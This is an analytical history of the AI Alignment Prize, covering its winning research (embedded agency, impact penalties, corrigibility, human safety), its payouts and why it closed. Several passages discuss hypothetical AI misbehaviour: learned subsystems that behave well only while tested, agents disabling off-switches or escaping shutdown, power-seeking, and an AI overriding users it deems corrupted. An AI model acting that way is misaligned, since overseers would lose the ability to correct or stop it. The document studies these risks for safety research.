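Demski and Garrabrant (2018) presented *Embedded Agency* as both text and a hand-drawn comic. A lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and they substantially updated every version in August 2020. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, Demski felt the old version had often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain".

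The revised version of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) begins with a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, the ideal agent that Kosoy's agenda starts from, is in the same position because it is outside every world it considers.

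Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller separates her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She can improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant use these facts to divide the subject into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They regard the four as parts of one problem, and say they are mostly reorganizing MIRI's earlier agenda.

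### Why an agent might take $5 instead of $10

Alexei can choose by working out what score each button would bring and pressing the best one. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about. If she knows herself well enough to predict it, she has trouble saying what would happen if she did something else. The usual method is to calculate the probability of a result given an action:

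P(result given action) = P(result and action) / P(action)

For an action that she is certain not to take, this is 0/0.

The "five-and-ten" problem shows that logic doesn't resolve her difficulty. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. In the revised paper, its program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the agent gets the bill it takes, no such proof should exist.

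Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. An agent that searches long enough will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true too.
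5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own mathematics is strong enough to prove this.
6. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
7. So S does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking it, and the proof is valid only because the agent turns down the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since a long search leads the agent to the proof.

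Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because this agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about what both bills are worth. In a world this simple, it would find the genuine proof first and take the $10. But someone could rewrite the world's program to do the same thing in a less predictable way. This would lengthen the genuine proof but barely lengthen the spurious one, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

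Giving the agent some doubt about itself often doesn't help either. If it is 95% sure it faces this problem, it can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. Doubt can also create new mistakes. For example, an agent that always turns left may believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then expect a right turn to go badly, and may keep turning left for that reason alone.

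A better remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. But this fails when other people respond to what kind of agent it is. For example, someone applying to be a security guard might get away with a single random theft, because even an excellent judge of character couldn't have foreseen it. The applicant would learn that stealing is profitable, but an interviewer would not hire anyone who stole habitually.

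People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to lose money like this. They argue that the standard theory of choice can't explain what people are doing when they consider an action they know they won't take.

Other agents that can predict Emmy cause further trouble, as in Newcomb's problem, which Oesterheld had studied in the first round. The revised paper also describes a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so each high card will cost her a dollar and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

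Alice should therefore decide before the draw to keep her card hidden, and stick to this even when the card is low. Updateless decision theory gives the same answer, because an agent following it does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. However, the earlier self has to foresee every situation, which is hard for an agent smaller than its world.

### Models, successors and parts

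A Bayesian learner's best guarantees assume that the true world is among its hypotheses. Emmy's hypotheses can't include the true world in full detail, because an exact model of it would have to include Emmy and the model in her head. She can still predict nearly as well as her best hypothesis, but her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates of averages and causes may be badly wrong. Kosoy's incomplete models are an attempt to get useful guarantees in this situation.

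A model can also change what it describes. Suppose someone maps a road that is still under construction, and the builders see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so that no map will be accurate. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, theorists get around this problem by having players choose at random.

Emmy may also know the laws of her world without having worked out what follows from them. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, and no computable method can assign probabilities that are consistent with all of mathematics. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a partial solution. Roughly, it protects a reasoner only from losing bets that a quick enough calculation could find.

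Robust delegation is about trusting a smarter successor, which may be a machine the agent builds or the agent itself after years of learning. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem again and becomes inconsistent. If it trusts the successor for no reason, it may put off a job forever, because it can always count on doing it later.

The successor has a problem too, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to helping a toddler whose ideas about the world make little sense and who will seem to want almost anything if asked the right questions. They also write that anything "marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". A successor that wants its maker to be satisfied could change what the maker wants, for example by handing out a drug that makes people want only the drug.

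The last area, subsystem alignment, concerns conflict inside the agent. An agent that builds houses might create a helper whose only goal is to build stairs, and the helper may do so at the expense of the house. Conflict can also arise by accident, when a search through many possible programs finds one that is itself good at pursuing goals. That program's goals may differ from the goal the search was meant to serve, and it may behave well during testing only because doing so gets it selected.

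Testing alone gives little protection. Suppose a builder needs a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print 1 for an extremely long time and then print 0. To be sure of a program by watching it, the builder would have to wait longer than the slowest of these takes to print its 0. That wait grows faster with program length than any computable function, and so does the average wait over all programs of that length. Real builders can learn more by looking inside, as Slepnev had urged contestants to do after the first round.

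### How people have used Embedded Agency

The sequence gave researchers a common description of problems that MIRI had presented one by one. GreaterWrong's *Embedded Agency*, a topic page on an alternative site for reading LessWrong, describes the sequence as the canonical explanation of the idea, but adds that embedded agency is not a fully formalized research agenda. A reading group in Cambridge assigned the sequence before a talk. The notice, Engineering Safe AI's *Embedded Agency*, says that people disagree about whether such theory is key to AI safety.

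Demski and Garrabrant didn't try to settle that disagreement. They presented the problems as an intellectual puzzle and compared their work to science rather than engineering. They thought it would be bad if developers of powerful AI were still using confused concepts of agency, and they doubted that researchers would clear up all the confusion while building more capable systems. This is a reasonable bet on basic research, but it doesn't give skeptics a specific failure to look for.

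The fourth area has had the most direct follow-up. Garrabrant co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which studies in detail how a trained system could end up pursuing goals of its own. Researchers have also made progress on agents that model each other, and by November 2025 they had extended the theory of AIXI to embedded agents that can form consistent predictions of one another. These agents are still idealized, so the result doesn't show how a small agent could manage with a small model.

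### Turner's penalty for changing what the agent can do

Turner had also won money in the third round. He was a former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and CHAI (2019) announced his new award on the day of the results. In September, he had written so much for a long post about his new impact measure that he hurt his wrists. John Maxwell, a first-round winner, was among the friends who helped him keep working. The winning post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, appeared on December 28 and introduced a paper with a simpler version of the idea.

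His earlier whitelisting agent checked for forbidden changes to objects. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead gives the agent extra ("auxiliary") goals and penalizes it for anything that changes how well it could achieve them, without using a list of objects or changes. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves the vase. If the designers have given the agent the wrong task, the goal they intended may well be among those hindered.

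The 2018 post defines the attainable utility of a goal u as follows:

Q_u(action) = the expected score on u if the agent takes the action now and then does its best for u

The agent doesn't actually pursue u. It only estimates how well it could. The post has no formula for the penalty, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the following one in the revised text of 2020:

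penalty(action) = sum over the auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

scale = sum over the auxiliary goals of Q(doing nothing)

adjusted reward = reward − λ · penalty / scale

The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the scale means it doesn't matter whether the auxiliary goals award points in ones or in thousands.

For example, suppose a robot has to move a box, with λ set to 0.67 and two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers and sweeping the floor. If it does nothing, it could score 6 on flowers and 4 on sweeping, so the scale is their sum, 10. The short route breaks a vase, which leaves the robot unable to arrange flowers and makes sweeping harder. The detour takes a little time. The robot could also take control of every other robot in the building, which would make it better at both goals.

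| Action | Flowers | Sweeping | Penalty | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 3 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 1 | 1 − 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.53 |
| Detour | 5.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.03 = 0.88 |
| Take control of the other robots | 12 | 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 | 1 − 0.67 × 1 = 0.33 |

The robot takes the detour, although nobody has told it that vases matter.

The last action is penalized even though it improves the agent's abilities. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that is about to be shut down. Once it is off, it can't achieve anything, so escaping shutdown raises its score on every auxiliary goal. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage escape, but penalizing gains as well gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown.

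The agent also has to compare acting with doing nothing at each step, starting from its current situation. If it always compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to offset its earlier actions, for example by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that was about to destroy it.

### Tests in small and large worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with relative reachability, a measure by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

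| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

AUP's better results come mostly from the two design choices just described. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same choices. More surprisingly, random goals work at all. In the crate test, as few as five were enough, which suggests that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

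These results differ from those in the winning version, where one set of runs of the crate test succeeded only 14 times out of 20. Turner wrote at the time that this looked low, and he replaced the figures after further experiments.

The agent that passed every test could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Under the paper's formulas, the agent can expect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points if it disables the switch now. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, when it should be about 250. An agent with a model can avoid this problem by looking several steps ahead.

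Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife is a game with billions of possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. It was also meant to avoid disturbing green cells, but the reward did not account for them. This time the agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network generated from what the agent saw while moving at random.

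On the easiest task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and eventually earned more reward. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 111% of the reward. It did less well on the other two tasks, causing 63% as many side effects and earning less reward on one, and causing about three quarters as many on the other. A simple penalty for changing any cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on both of those tasks, but earned less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the simple penalty usually earned nothing.

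### Objections and later use of the measure

A reader of Turner's September post doubted that such an agent would do anything useful, thinking it hard for a measure to prevent every catastrophe without referring to human values and still let the agent work. The experiments showed that the concern was fair. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary score to zero. The penalty then equaled the scale, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the designers raised λ far enough.

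Turner's answer was to start with a very cautious agent and gradually relax the limit until the agent became useful. Demski pointed out that people would be tempted to keep relaxing it past that point. Turner agreed but knew of no automatic way to find the right level without relying on value judgments.

Another reader worried about penalizing gains. A button that shuts the agent down might be a supervisor's instruction, which the agent should obey, or just an obstacle. A measure based only on the agent's abilities can't distinguish these cases. GreaterWrong's *Impact Measures* also lists two posts from July 2020 in which Stuart Armstrong examined how impact penalties can be inconsistent over time, so that an agent may later have an incentive to abandon an earlier plan.

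A more basic objection is that AUP protects the agent's abilities and not anyone else's. If a robot locks the only toolbox and keeps the key, its own options hardly change, but everyone else has lost the tools. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses this and studies agents that consider their effects on others. Turner had considered using people's abilities in the original measure, but found that too complicated and thought the agent's own abilities gave better behavior.

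Turner came to see power-seeking as the main danger the penalty addresses, since an agent that gains resources and control can do better at almost any goal. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the work on AUP. He has since rejected an assumption behind that work, that reward functions specify an agent's goals, and now warns readers that the winning post contains this misconception. In his view, reward shapes a system during training but does not necessarily become its goal.

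The AI Alignment Forum's *Impact Regularization* still describes AUP as one of the two main approaches to limiting an AI's impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the original AUP needs the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do something unwanted. They extend the idea, first tested on vases and crates, to AI agents that edit software. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts the level of caution as it runs.

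### Carey and the stop button

Carey's entry deals with corrigibility, for which the usual example is a stop button. An agent that can score more by continuing to work has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Counterfactual approaches try to remove this reason by having the agent plan for a hypothetical situation, such as one in which nobody will press the button, so that it gains nothing by guarding it.

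Carey addressed three problems with designs of this kind. In the simplest version, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, which could lead it to accept bad bets. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and the agent is offered a bet that wins $1 if nobody does and loses $100 if somebody does. The agent would accept, expecting to win $1, although the bet loses $49.50 on average. A good design has to remove the agent's interest in the button without distorting its other decisions.

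A later author proposed a different strategy based on counterfactuals and, in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, reported an objection to it from Nate Soares of MIRI. The author thought the strategy might still work for a stop button but accepted that Soares had raised a strong challenge to using it for anything broader.

Carey went on to study incentives using causal diagrams, the tool that Everitt and Hutter had used in the second round. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Carey (2024) recalls conversations with Everitt in 2019 about what such models might contribute. Part of the thesis is about when information can help an agent make a better decision, and it ends with a discussion of how causal models succeed and fail as a model of AI safety.

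Carey also returned to shutdown. One proof from 2023 starts with the situations in which a person should ask an agent to shut down because shutting down has a higher expected value than continuing. It then adds a large penalty to the agent's utility function for staying on in those situations. The penalty makes continuing look worse without changing the value of shutting down, so the person still has a reason to ask. This approach differs from making the agent ignore the button, and it depends on people being able to judge when to press it.

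### Dai on whether people are safe

Dai questioned that ability in two posts. Most alignment plans rely on people at some point to supply goals, judge behavior or correct mistakes. Dai argued that researchers shouldn't start by assuming people are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, or on inputs designed to fool them. Human values also developed under a narrow range of conditions, and Dai saw no reason to expect them to be more reliable outside it.

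An AI could therefore do harm while faithfully trying to help. It might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development couldn't keep up. Dai considered this the first of the two neglected problems. The second is that people may deliberately use AI systems to manipulate one another's values.

Dai thought AI designers had an obligation not to make these problems worse and an opportunity to reduce them. One proposal was to give an AI the ultimate goal of doing what idealized people would want after long reflection in a safe and familiar environment. No computer could work that out in advance, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and return to its original goal. This protects against the AI following corrupted users,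 but an AI that may decide its users are corrupted also has grounds for ignoring their corrections.

Dai also worried that AI might speed up some kinds of thinking much more than others. Technology could advance quickly because it is fairly easy to check whether a machine works, while philosophy might fall behind because nobody knows how to check its answers. People would then gain new powers before they understood how to use them.

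One reader took nearly the opposite view of human safety, seeing reflection as the danger and instinct as the safeguard, since a person whose grand theory calls for mass killing may still have a gut feeling that it is wrong. Dai replied with a case where instinct is little help. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it all right to turn the game off if you save it first? What if you never plan to restart it, or identical creatures are living in another copy? Always leaving the game on isn't a safe answer, because it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai eventually suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other.

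Another reader hoped to avoid the problem by training the people who supervise an AI. Christiano answered that people have two roles in iterated amplification. Some help train the AI to reason in a corrigible way, and careful selection and training could make them more reliable. Others are the users the AI eventually serves, and trained supervisors can't replace them because the aim is to help those users get what they want.

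Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essay on corrigibility mentioned only one person, the overseer. Christiano said he imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. Dai replied that the AI would then be corrigible to the user only within company policy, since it would refuse to explain how to hack into a bank. The user also couldn't modify the AI or switch it off, and corrigibility had originally meant allowing that. Christiano said he was less convinced than before that corrigibility was the right way to think about what happens inside amplification, but he still thought it described well how the finished system should behave.

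Dai's question has proved hard to turn into a research program. *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a later reply, argues that AI will inevitably influence people's values once they live closely with it. It will become harder to work out what people would have valued without AI, and a change that is corruption under one ethical system can be an improvement under another. This weakens any plan that depends on keeping values as they were, but a designer can still try to prevent obvious manipulation without a complete theory of moral progress.

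The term "human-AI safety" is still a topic on the Alignment Forum. Its page, *Human-AI Safety*, includes later posts by others, including one by Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers on how people and AI can complement each other in oversight. But the page remains a stub, and its four most relevant posts are all by Dai.

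## Who was paid, whether newcomers came, and why the prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the fourth round's winners and closed the prize on January 20, 2019, in *Announcement*. They wrote that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and they didn't think it was worth continuing in its current form. In the 41 comments that GreaterWrong's archive lists under the post, winners, organizers and people who had never entered argued about who the prize had reached and whether it should have ended.

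### The accounts

| Round | Entries | Awards | Promised minimum | Paid | Paid per entry | Entries per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | About $375 | About 5 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 0.4 |
| Total | About 100 | 17 | $35,000 | $60,000 | About $600 | |

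The weekly figure for the third round is calculated from mid-April, when the organizers opened that round. LessWrong's wiki page on the prize gives a total of $50,000, but this is an addition error, because the four payouts it lists add up to $60,000.

The organizers paid more than five times as much per entry in the last round as in the first, so more generous payments didn't bring in more entries. Money may still have attracted entrants, because nobody deciding whether to enter knew how many others would, or that the judges would pay out twice the minimum in the last round. The minimum stayed the same after the second round. The average is also a poor guide to one person's chances. Four of the last ten entries won something, but a beginner competing against Garrabrant, Demski and Turner could hardly count on a 40% chance.

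The drop from 40 to 10 probably exaggerates how many people left. The early figures count entries, and one author could submit several. Only the last two figures clearly count people, with 12 in the third round and 10 in the fourth. But the third round was open for 11 weeks and the fourth for 24, so participation roughly leveled off if measured per round and fell by more than half if measured per week.

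### Fourteen winners

Fourteen people shared the 17 awards. The totals below split the two joint awards equally.

| Winner | Position at the time | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | 3 | $12,750 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | 3 | $11,500 |
| Alexander Turner | Student | 2 | $10,000 |
| Abram Demski | MIRI | 1 | $3,750 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute | 1 | $3,000 |
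| Tom Everitt | Australian National University and DeepMind | 1 | $2,500 |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | 1 | $2,500 |
| Ryan Carey | None listed in the results | 1 | $2,500 |
| Wei Dai | None listed in the results | 1 | $2,500 |
| Tobias Baumann | Foundational Research Institute | 1 | $2,000 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Foundational Research Institute | 1 | $2,000 |
| John Maxwell | Unaffiliated | 1 | $2,000 |
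| Alex Mennen | Unaffiliated | 1 | $2,000 |
| Alex Zhu | Unaffiliated | 1 | $1,000 |

Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner received $34,250, or about 57% of the money. The three winners from MIRI received $28,000, or 47%. Every round had at least one first-time winner, but more than half the money awarded after the first round ($24,750 of $45,000) went to previous winners.

The three winners whom the organizers listed as unaffiliated received $5,000 of the $30,000 paid in the first two rounds. Newcomers may have received even less, since someone can know the field well without being employed in it. Mennen's first post, for instance, dealt with a problem closely related to one in MIRI's agenda. Turner is the only winner who was clearly new to alignment.

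At least ten of the fourteen winners kept writing about alignment. Kosoy leads a small laboratory, Carey and Turner wrote doctoral theses, and Armstrong, Demski, Everitt, Garrabrant, Hutter and Oesterheld all published more alignment research. Six years after publishing a list of problems that philosophers might help with, Dai was still asking why so few of them work on alignment.

Most of the ten winners already had a job in the field when they won, or had been writing about its problems for some time, so crediting the prize with their careers would be a mistake. Turner's later career is the most interesting for judging the prize, because he could still have chosen another field.

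### A student's spare time

A commenter who worked on the LessWrong site observed that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. The commenter had not entered, and thought this was because they expected that anything good enough to win would take about a month. They suggested that smaller prizes for good efforts that didn't succeed might help.

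Turner answered that he was an exception. During the third round he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he had developed whitelisting in his spare time. He had no research funding during the school year, so he spent part of his time as a teaching assistant.

When asked how long it had taken, Turner estimated five to ten hours a week over a few months, plus a good deal of thinking on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. If "a few months" means three, that is between 65 and 130 hours, or roughly two to three weeks of full-time work, so the commenter's guess of a month was not far off. The second post took much less time. Demski's comment about clinginess got Turner thinking on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland. He found his solution after about five hours, then spent three more formalizing it and another five making it look nice.

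Turner's account also makes it doubtful that the prize drew him into the field. He had the main idea within an hour of first thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that lists side effects among its problems. He developed it for an application to CHAI, where he became an intern, and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. The prize did pay a newcomer $10,000 when he had little other support for research, and the contest gave him an audience.

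### Who wrote something because of the prize

The best evidence that the prize prompted work comes from two MIRI researchers. Garrabrant finished his post on Goodhart's law because of the first round. Kosoy wrote in the closing discussion that without the prize she probably would have written her research agenda much later or not at all. She said she was usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem, partly for objective reasons and partly as a matter of motivation. An essay without proofs seemed suitable for this contest, and in hindsight she thought writing it had been the right use of her time whether or not it won.

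Those two pieces earned $12,500, about a fifth of all the prize money. The prize led both authors to write up ideas they had so far kept in a draft or in their heads. It didn't bring either of them into alignment, which would have been a larger effect, but other people went on to use both pieces.

There is less evidence about people outside the institutes. Apart from the first-round entrant who wrote up an old idea for the competition, it mostly concerns what people intended to do. William, a doctoral student who never entered, had hoped to enter once he was further into his studies, because recognition and a little money would help him get his ideas "out the door". Someone else had not finished a piece in time for the last deadline and was looking forward to the next round. Another reader had considered writing more because of the prize but did no extra work.

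The money seems to have been secondary for several people. Maxwell, who had no institution behind him, said after the first round that the recognition was more important, and Everitt quoted this approvingly after the second. Mowshowitz and Slepnev posted the second round's results in April 2018. In a comment there, an entrant with several posts asked that, if he won, the judges name whichever of his posts they most wanted people to read. He expected a single post to get a bigger boost than each of three would, and said he wouldn't be offended if they left some out.

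Some entries posted in the same comments did not win. Someone signing as Roland submitted three proposals: interactive simulations of AI safety failures, a tax on the use of robots as heavy as the tax on human labor, and a movement to make people more self-sufficient. The last two were meant to slow the race to build AI. Another entry was an argument that dangerous AI was possible before 2030. The rules invited strategic work of this sort, but none of the 17 awards went to a piece mainly about economics or politics. Entrants with backgrounds in those subjects would have had little reason to try again.

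Another contributor to the thread, or possibly the same one, linked two articles on side effects and whitelists, which proposed that a robot should prioritize keeping future options open over completing its task. The contributor offered them as a comment rather than an entry because they had first appeared ten years earlier. Turner was about to win $2,500 for work on whitelists. The rule about publication dates had a good purpose, but it prevented the prize from rewarding people who had worked on a problem early.

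### How professional winners affected everyone else

One entrant thought about 30 people had tried alignment early on and then become discouraged, because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could hope to write. That figure is the number of entries in the first round minus the number in the last, so it assumes each entry came from a different person. But the entrant had felt the same discouragement in the second round, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only reason to continue.

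Another commenter had lost interest because most of the winners seemed to have a certain standing and would have done their work anyway, so entering didn't seem worth the bother. After the first round, the prize seemed to this commenter to reward the best alignment work of the previous few months rather than encourage new work, and they stopped thinking about it until the closing announcement. A third person shared this impression but had never felt part of the intended audience.

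These comments come from a handful of people who chose to reply in one thread, and anyone who had completely forgotten about the prize wouldn't have been there to say so. One participant suggested surveying the applicants for this reason. The complaint does fit the accounts, however. Kosoy was among the winners in each of the first three rounds, and Garrabrant was at or near the top in two of them.

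One person who disagreed with the complaint accepted that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway was, in itself, "burning cash", but argued that the payments were meant to change what other people expected. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, they will win for a while. Other promising people will gradually notice the steady rewards, and some will work to become good enough to win, which could easily take more than a year. Anyone expecting important work from unknown people within about six months would have to believe both that alignment is fairly tractable and that many people can make progress on it.

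On this view, the organizers should have promised from the start to run the prize for a substantial time. People would then have begun work on ideas that take six months to develop, confident that the prize would still be running when they finished. The same commenter acknowledged that such a promise requires a lot of money and trust. Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced each new round only with the results of the last one, so entrants could not plan beyond the next deadline. The prize ran for fourteen months, so its record doesn't show whether a longer commitment would have worked.

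### Slepnev's reasons for stopping

Slepnev suggested canceling the prize, and the others agreed. He thought it offered little money or prestige. In his view, people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", which would cause other problems, and he didn't believe anybody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought the real solution was more prestige, but that this is hard to supply "unless you have a stash of it somewhere".

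Slepnev also suggested that novelty had brought people to the first two rounds and then worn off. Ten times the money might reverse the decline, but he expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

A persistent questioner thought he was giving up too early. Four rounds were not much data, and entries should not keep falling in a straight line, because a contest with fewer entrants gives each of them a better chance. The arithmetic is simple if everybody is equally likely to win:

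expected money per entry = prize pool / number of entries

A $10,000 pool pays an average of $250 per entry if there are 40 entries and $1,000 if there are 10. If ten people are willing to write up an idea for an expected $1,000, participation will settle at about ten. The questioner added that if a round ever produced nothing worth a prize, the organizers could cancel then and lose very little.

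Slepnev replied that prestige, a stronger incentive than money, worked the other way. A contest that few people enter carries less prestige, so a drop in entries leads to a further drop. Both arguments are sound as far as they go, and which effect is stronger depends on why people enter. The remarks by Maxwell and Everitt support Slepnev. The nearly equal numbers of participants in the last two rounds support the questioner only if one ignores that the fourth round was longer.

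His main reason for stopping was more personal. He wrote that it isn't fun to work on a project that doesn't grow, even for an important cause. He could either cancel the prize or change it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changes. Someone who still considered the prize a good way to spend money commented that it mainly took up time. The questioner asked whose time this meant, and got no answer in the thread. LessWrong's wiki page describes it as the organizers' time, which is plausible given how many drafts they had read and answered by email.

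None of this shows that the results were poor for the price. The questioner thought they weren't so bad, and asked what would have counted as success and whether any other use of the money was clearly better. One person answered that AI safety camps, where beginners work on projects together, had been significantly more effective, but gave no figures. AI Impacts roughly estimated that one industry safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, so the entire prize cost as much as ten weeks of such a researcher's time. That comparison makes the published ideas from the seventeen awards look cheaper than they were, because MIRI, the universities and DeepMind had already paid many of the winners to do the work.

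### Making a living from prizes

The questioner also proposed a much larger experiment, in which all the prizes in the field together would pay enough, and regularly enough, for a productive researcher to expect to live on them. Judges would drop the fixed rounds and pay whenever somebody produced an advance above a certain standard. The questioner asked whether this would take a stupidly large sum and, if so, what problems that would cause. Slepnev's replies in the thread don't address the idea.

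According to the prize's own accounts, Garrabrant won the most, earning $12,750 in fourteen months, or about $11,000 a year. To live on $60,000 a year, he would have needed prizes between five and six times as large. That is within the range the questioner had in mind, up to ten times the existing budget. But it would support only the most successful contestant. Everyone else would need a far larger increase, and a beginner would have to get through months without knowing whether any money was coming.

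Slepnev's point about prestige can be compared with the history of prizes in science. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) screened roughly 2,700 international prizes. Half of the 99 most prestigious began after 1980 and a third after 2000, so a prize can gain high standing without a long history. But the total purse has doubled since 2000, and new prestigious prizes seem to be getting more expensive to create. Slepnev had no prestige to draw on, but a donor with enough money and patience might have been able to build it up. The AI Alignment Prize, which paid $5,000 or $7,500 for first place, was not a serious attempt to do that.

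### Separating honor from income

The most detailed proposal for redesigning the prize was based on a suspicion that salaried professionals had discouraged everyone else from entering. It would have split the prize in two. One would resemble the well-known prizes in other sciences and raise the field's prestige. The other would pay people who couldn't otherwise get funding, or offer an alternative source of funding with better incentives. The second prize would run continuously and accept nominations as well as entries, and its judges could raise or lower the standard over time depending on the budget and the submissions.

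From each award, the second prize would subtract whatever formal funding the winner had already received for the work, including salary, grants and other prizes:

payment = value of the award − funding already received for the work

Suppose the judges consider a piece worth $5,000. An author who wrote it unpaid in the evenings gets the full $5,000. An author who had a $4,000 grant for it gets $1,000. A salaried researcher who spent a month of paid time on it gets no money but remains eligible for the honorary prize.

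In the first two rounds, only the $5,000 that went to unaffiliated winners would clearly have been exempt from the deduction, though Turner's first award probably would have been too. Everitt and Hutter would have competed for the honorary prize, for which it wouldn't matter whether their long report was already under way.

The two-prize design resolves the earlier dispute over counterfactual work better than anything proposed at the time. Christiano had objected that winners would have to pretend the prize had motivated them. Under this design they would only have to report their income, which is much easier to check than a motive. The calculation would still be awkward in places, since it isn't obvious how much of a MIRI salary should be attributed to one blog post, or whether a teaching assistant's pay counts as support for research done after class. The rule would also miss cases like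 Kosoy's, where the prize led a salaried person to write something valuable. The honorary prize might still have had that effect, since Kosoy needed an occasion that suited an essay.

Readers also suggested simpler changes. One wanted the organizers to accept nominations so that authors wouldn't have to nominate themselves. Another thought the prize could last if it ran much less often, perhaps once every two years.

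### Teaching beginners instead

After reading Turner's account, one participant wrote that they had also come to alignment by thinking about it for fun in spare moments. They concluded that the money would be better spent on bringing more people into the field than on a prize for the best work. A program with that aim probably shouldn't be a competition, they wrote, because "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes." They suggested that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better.

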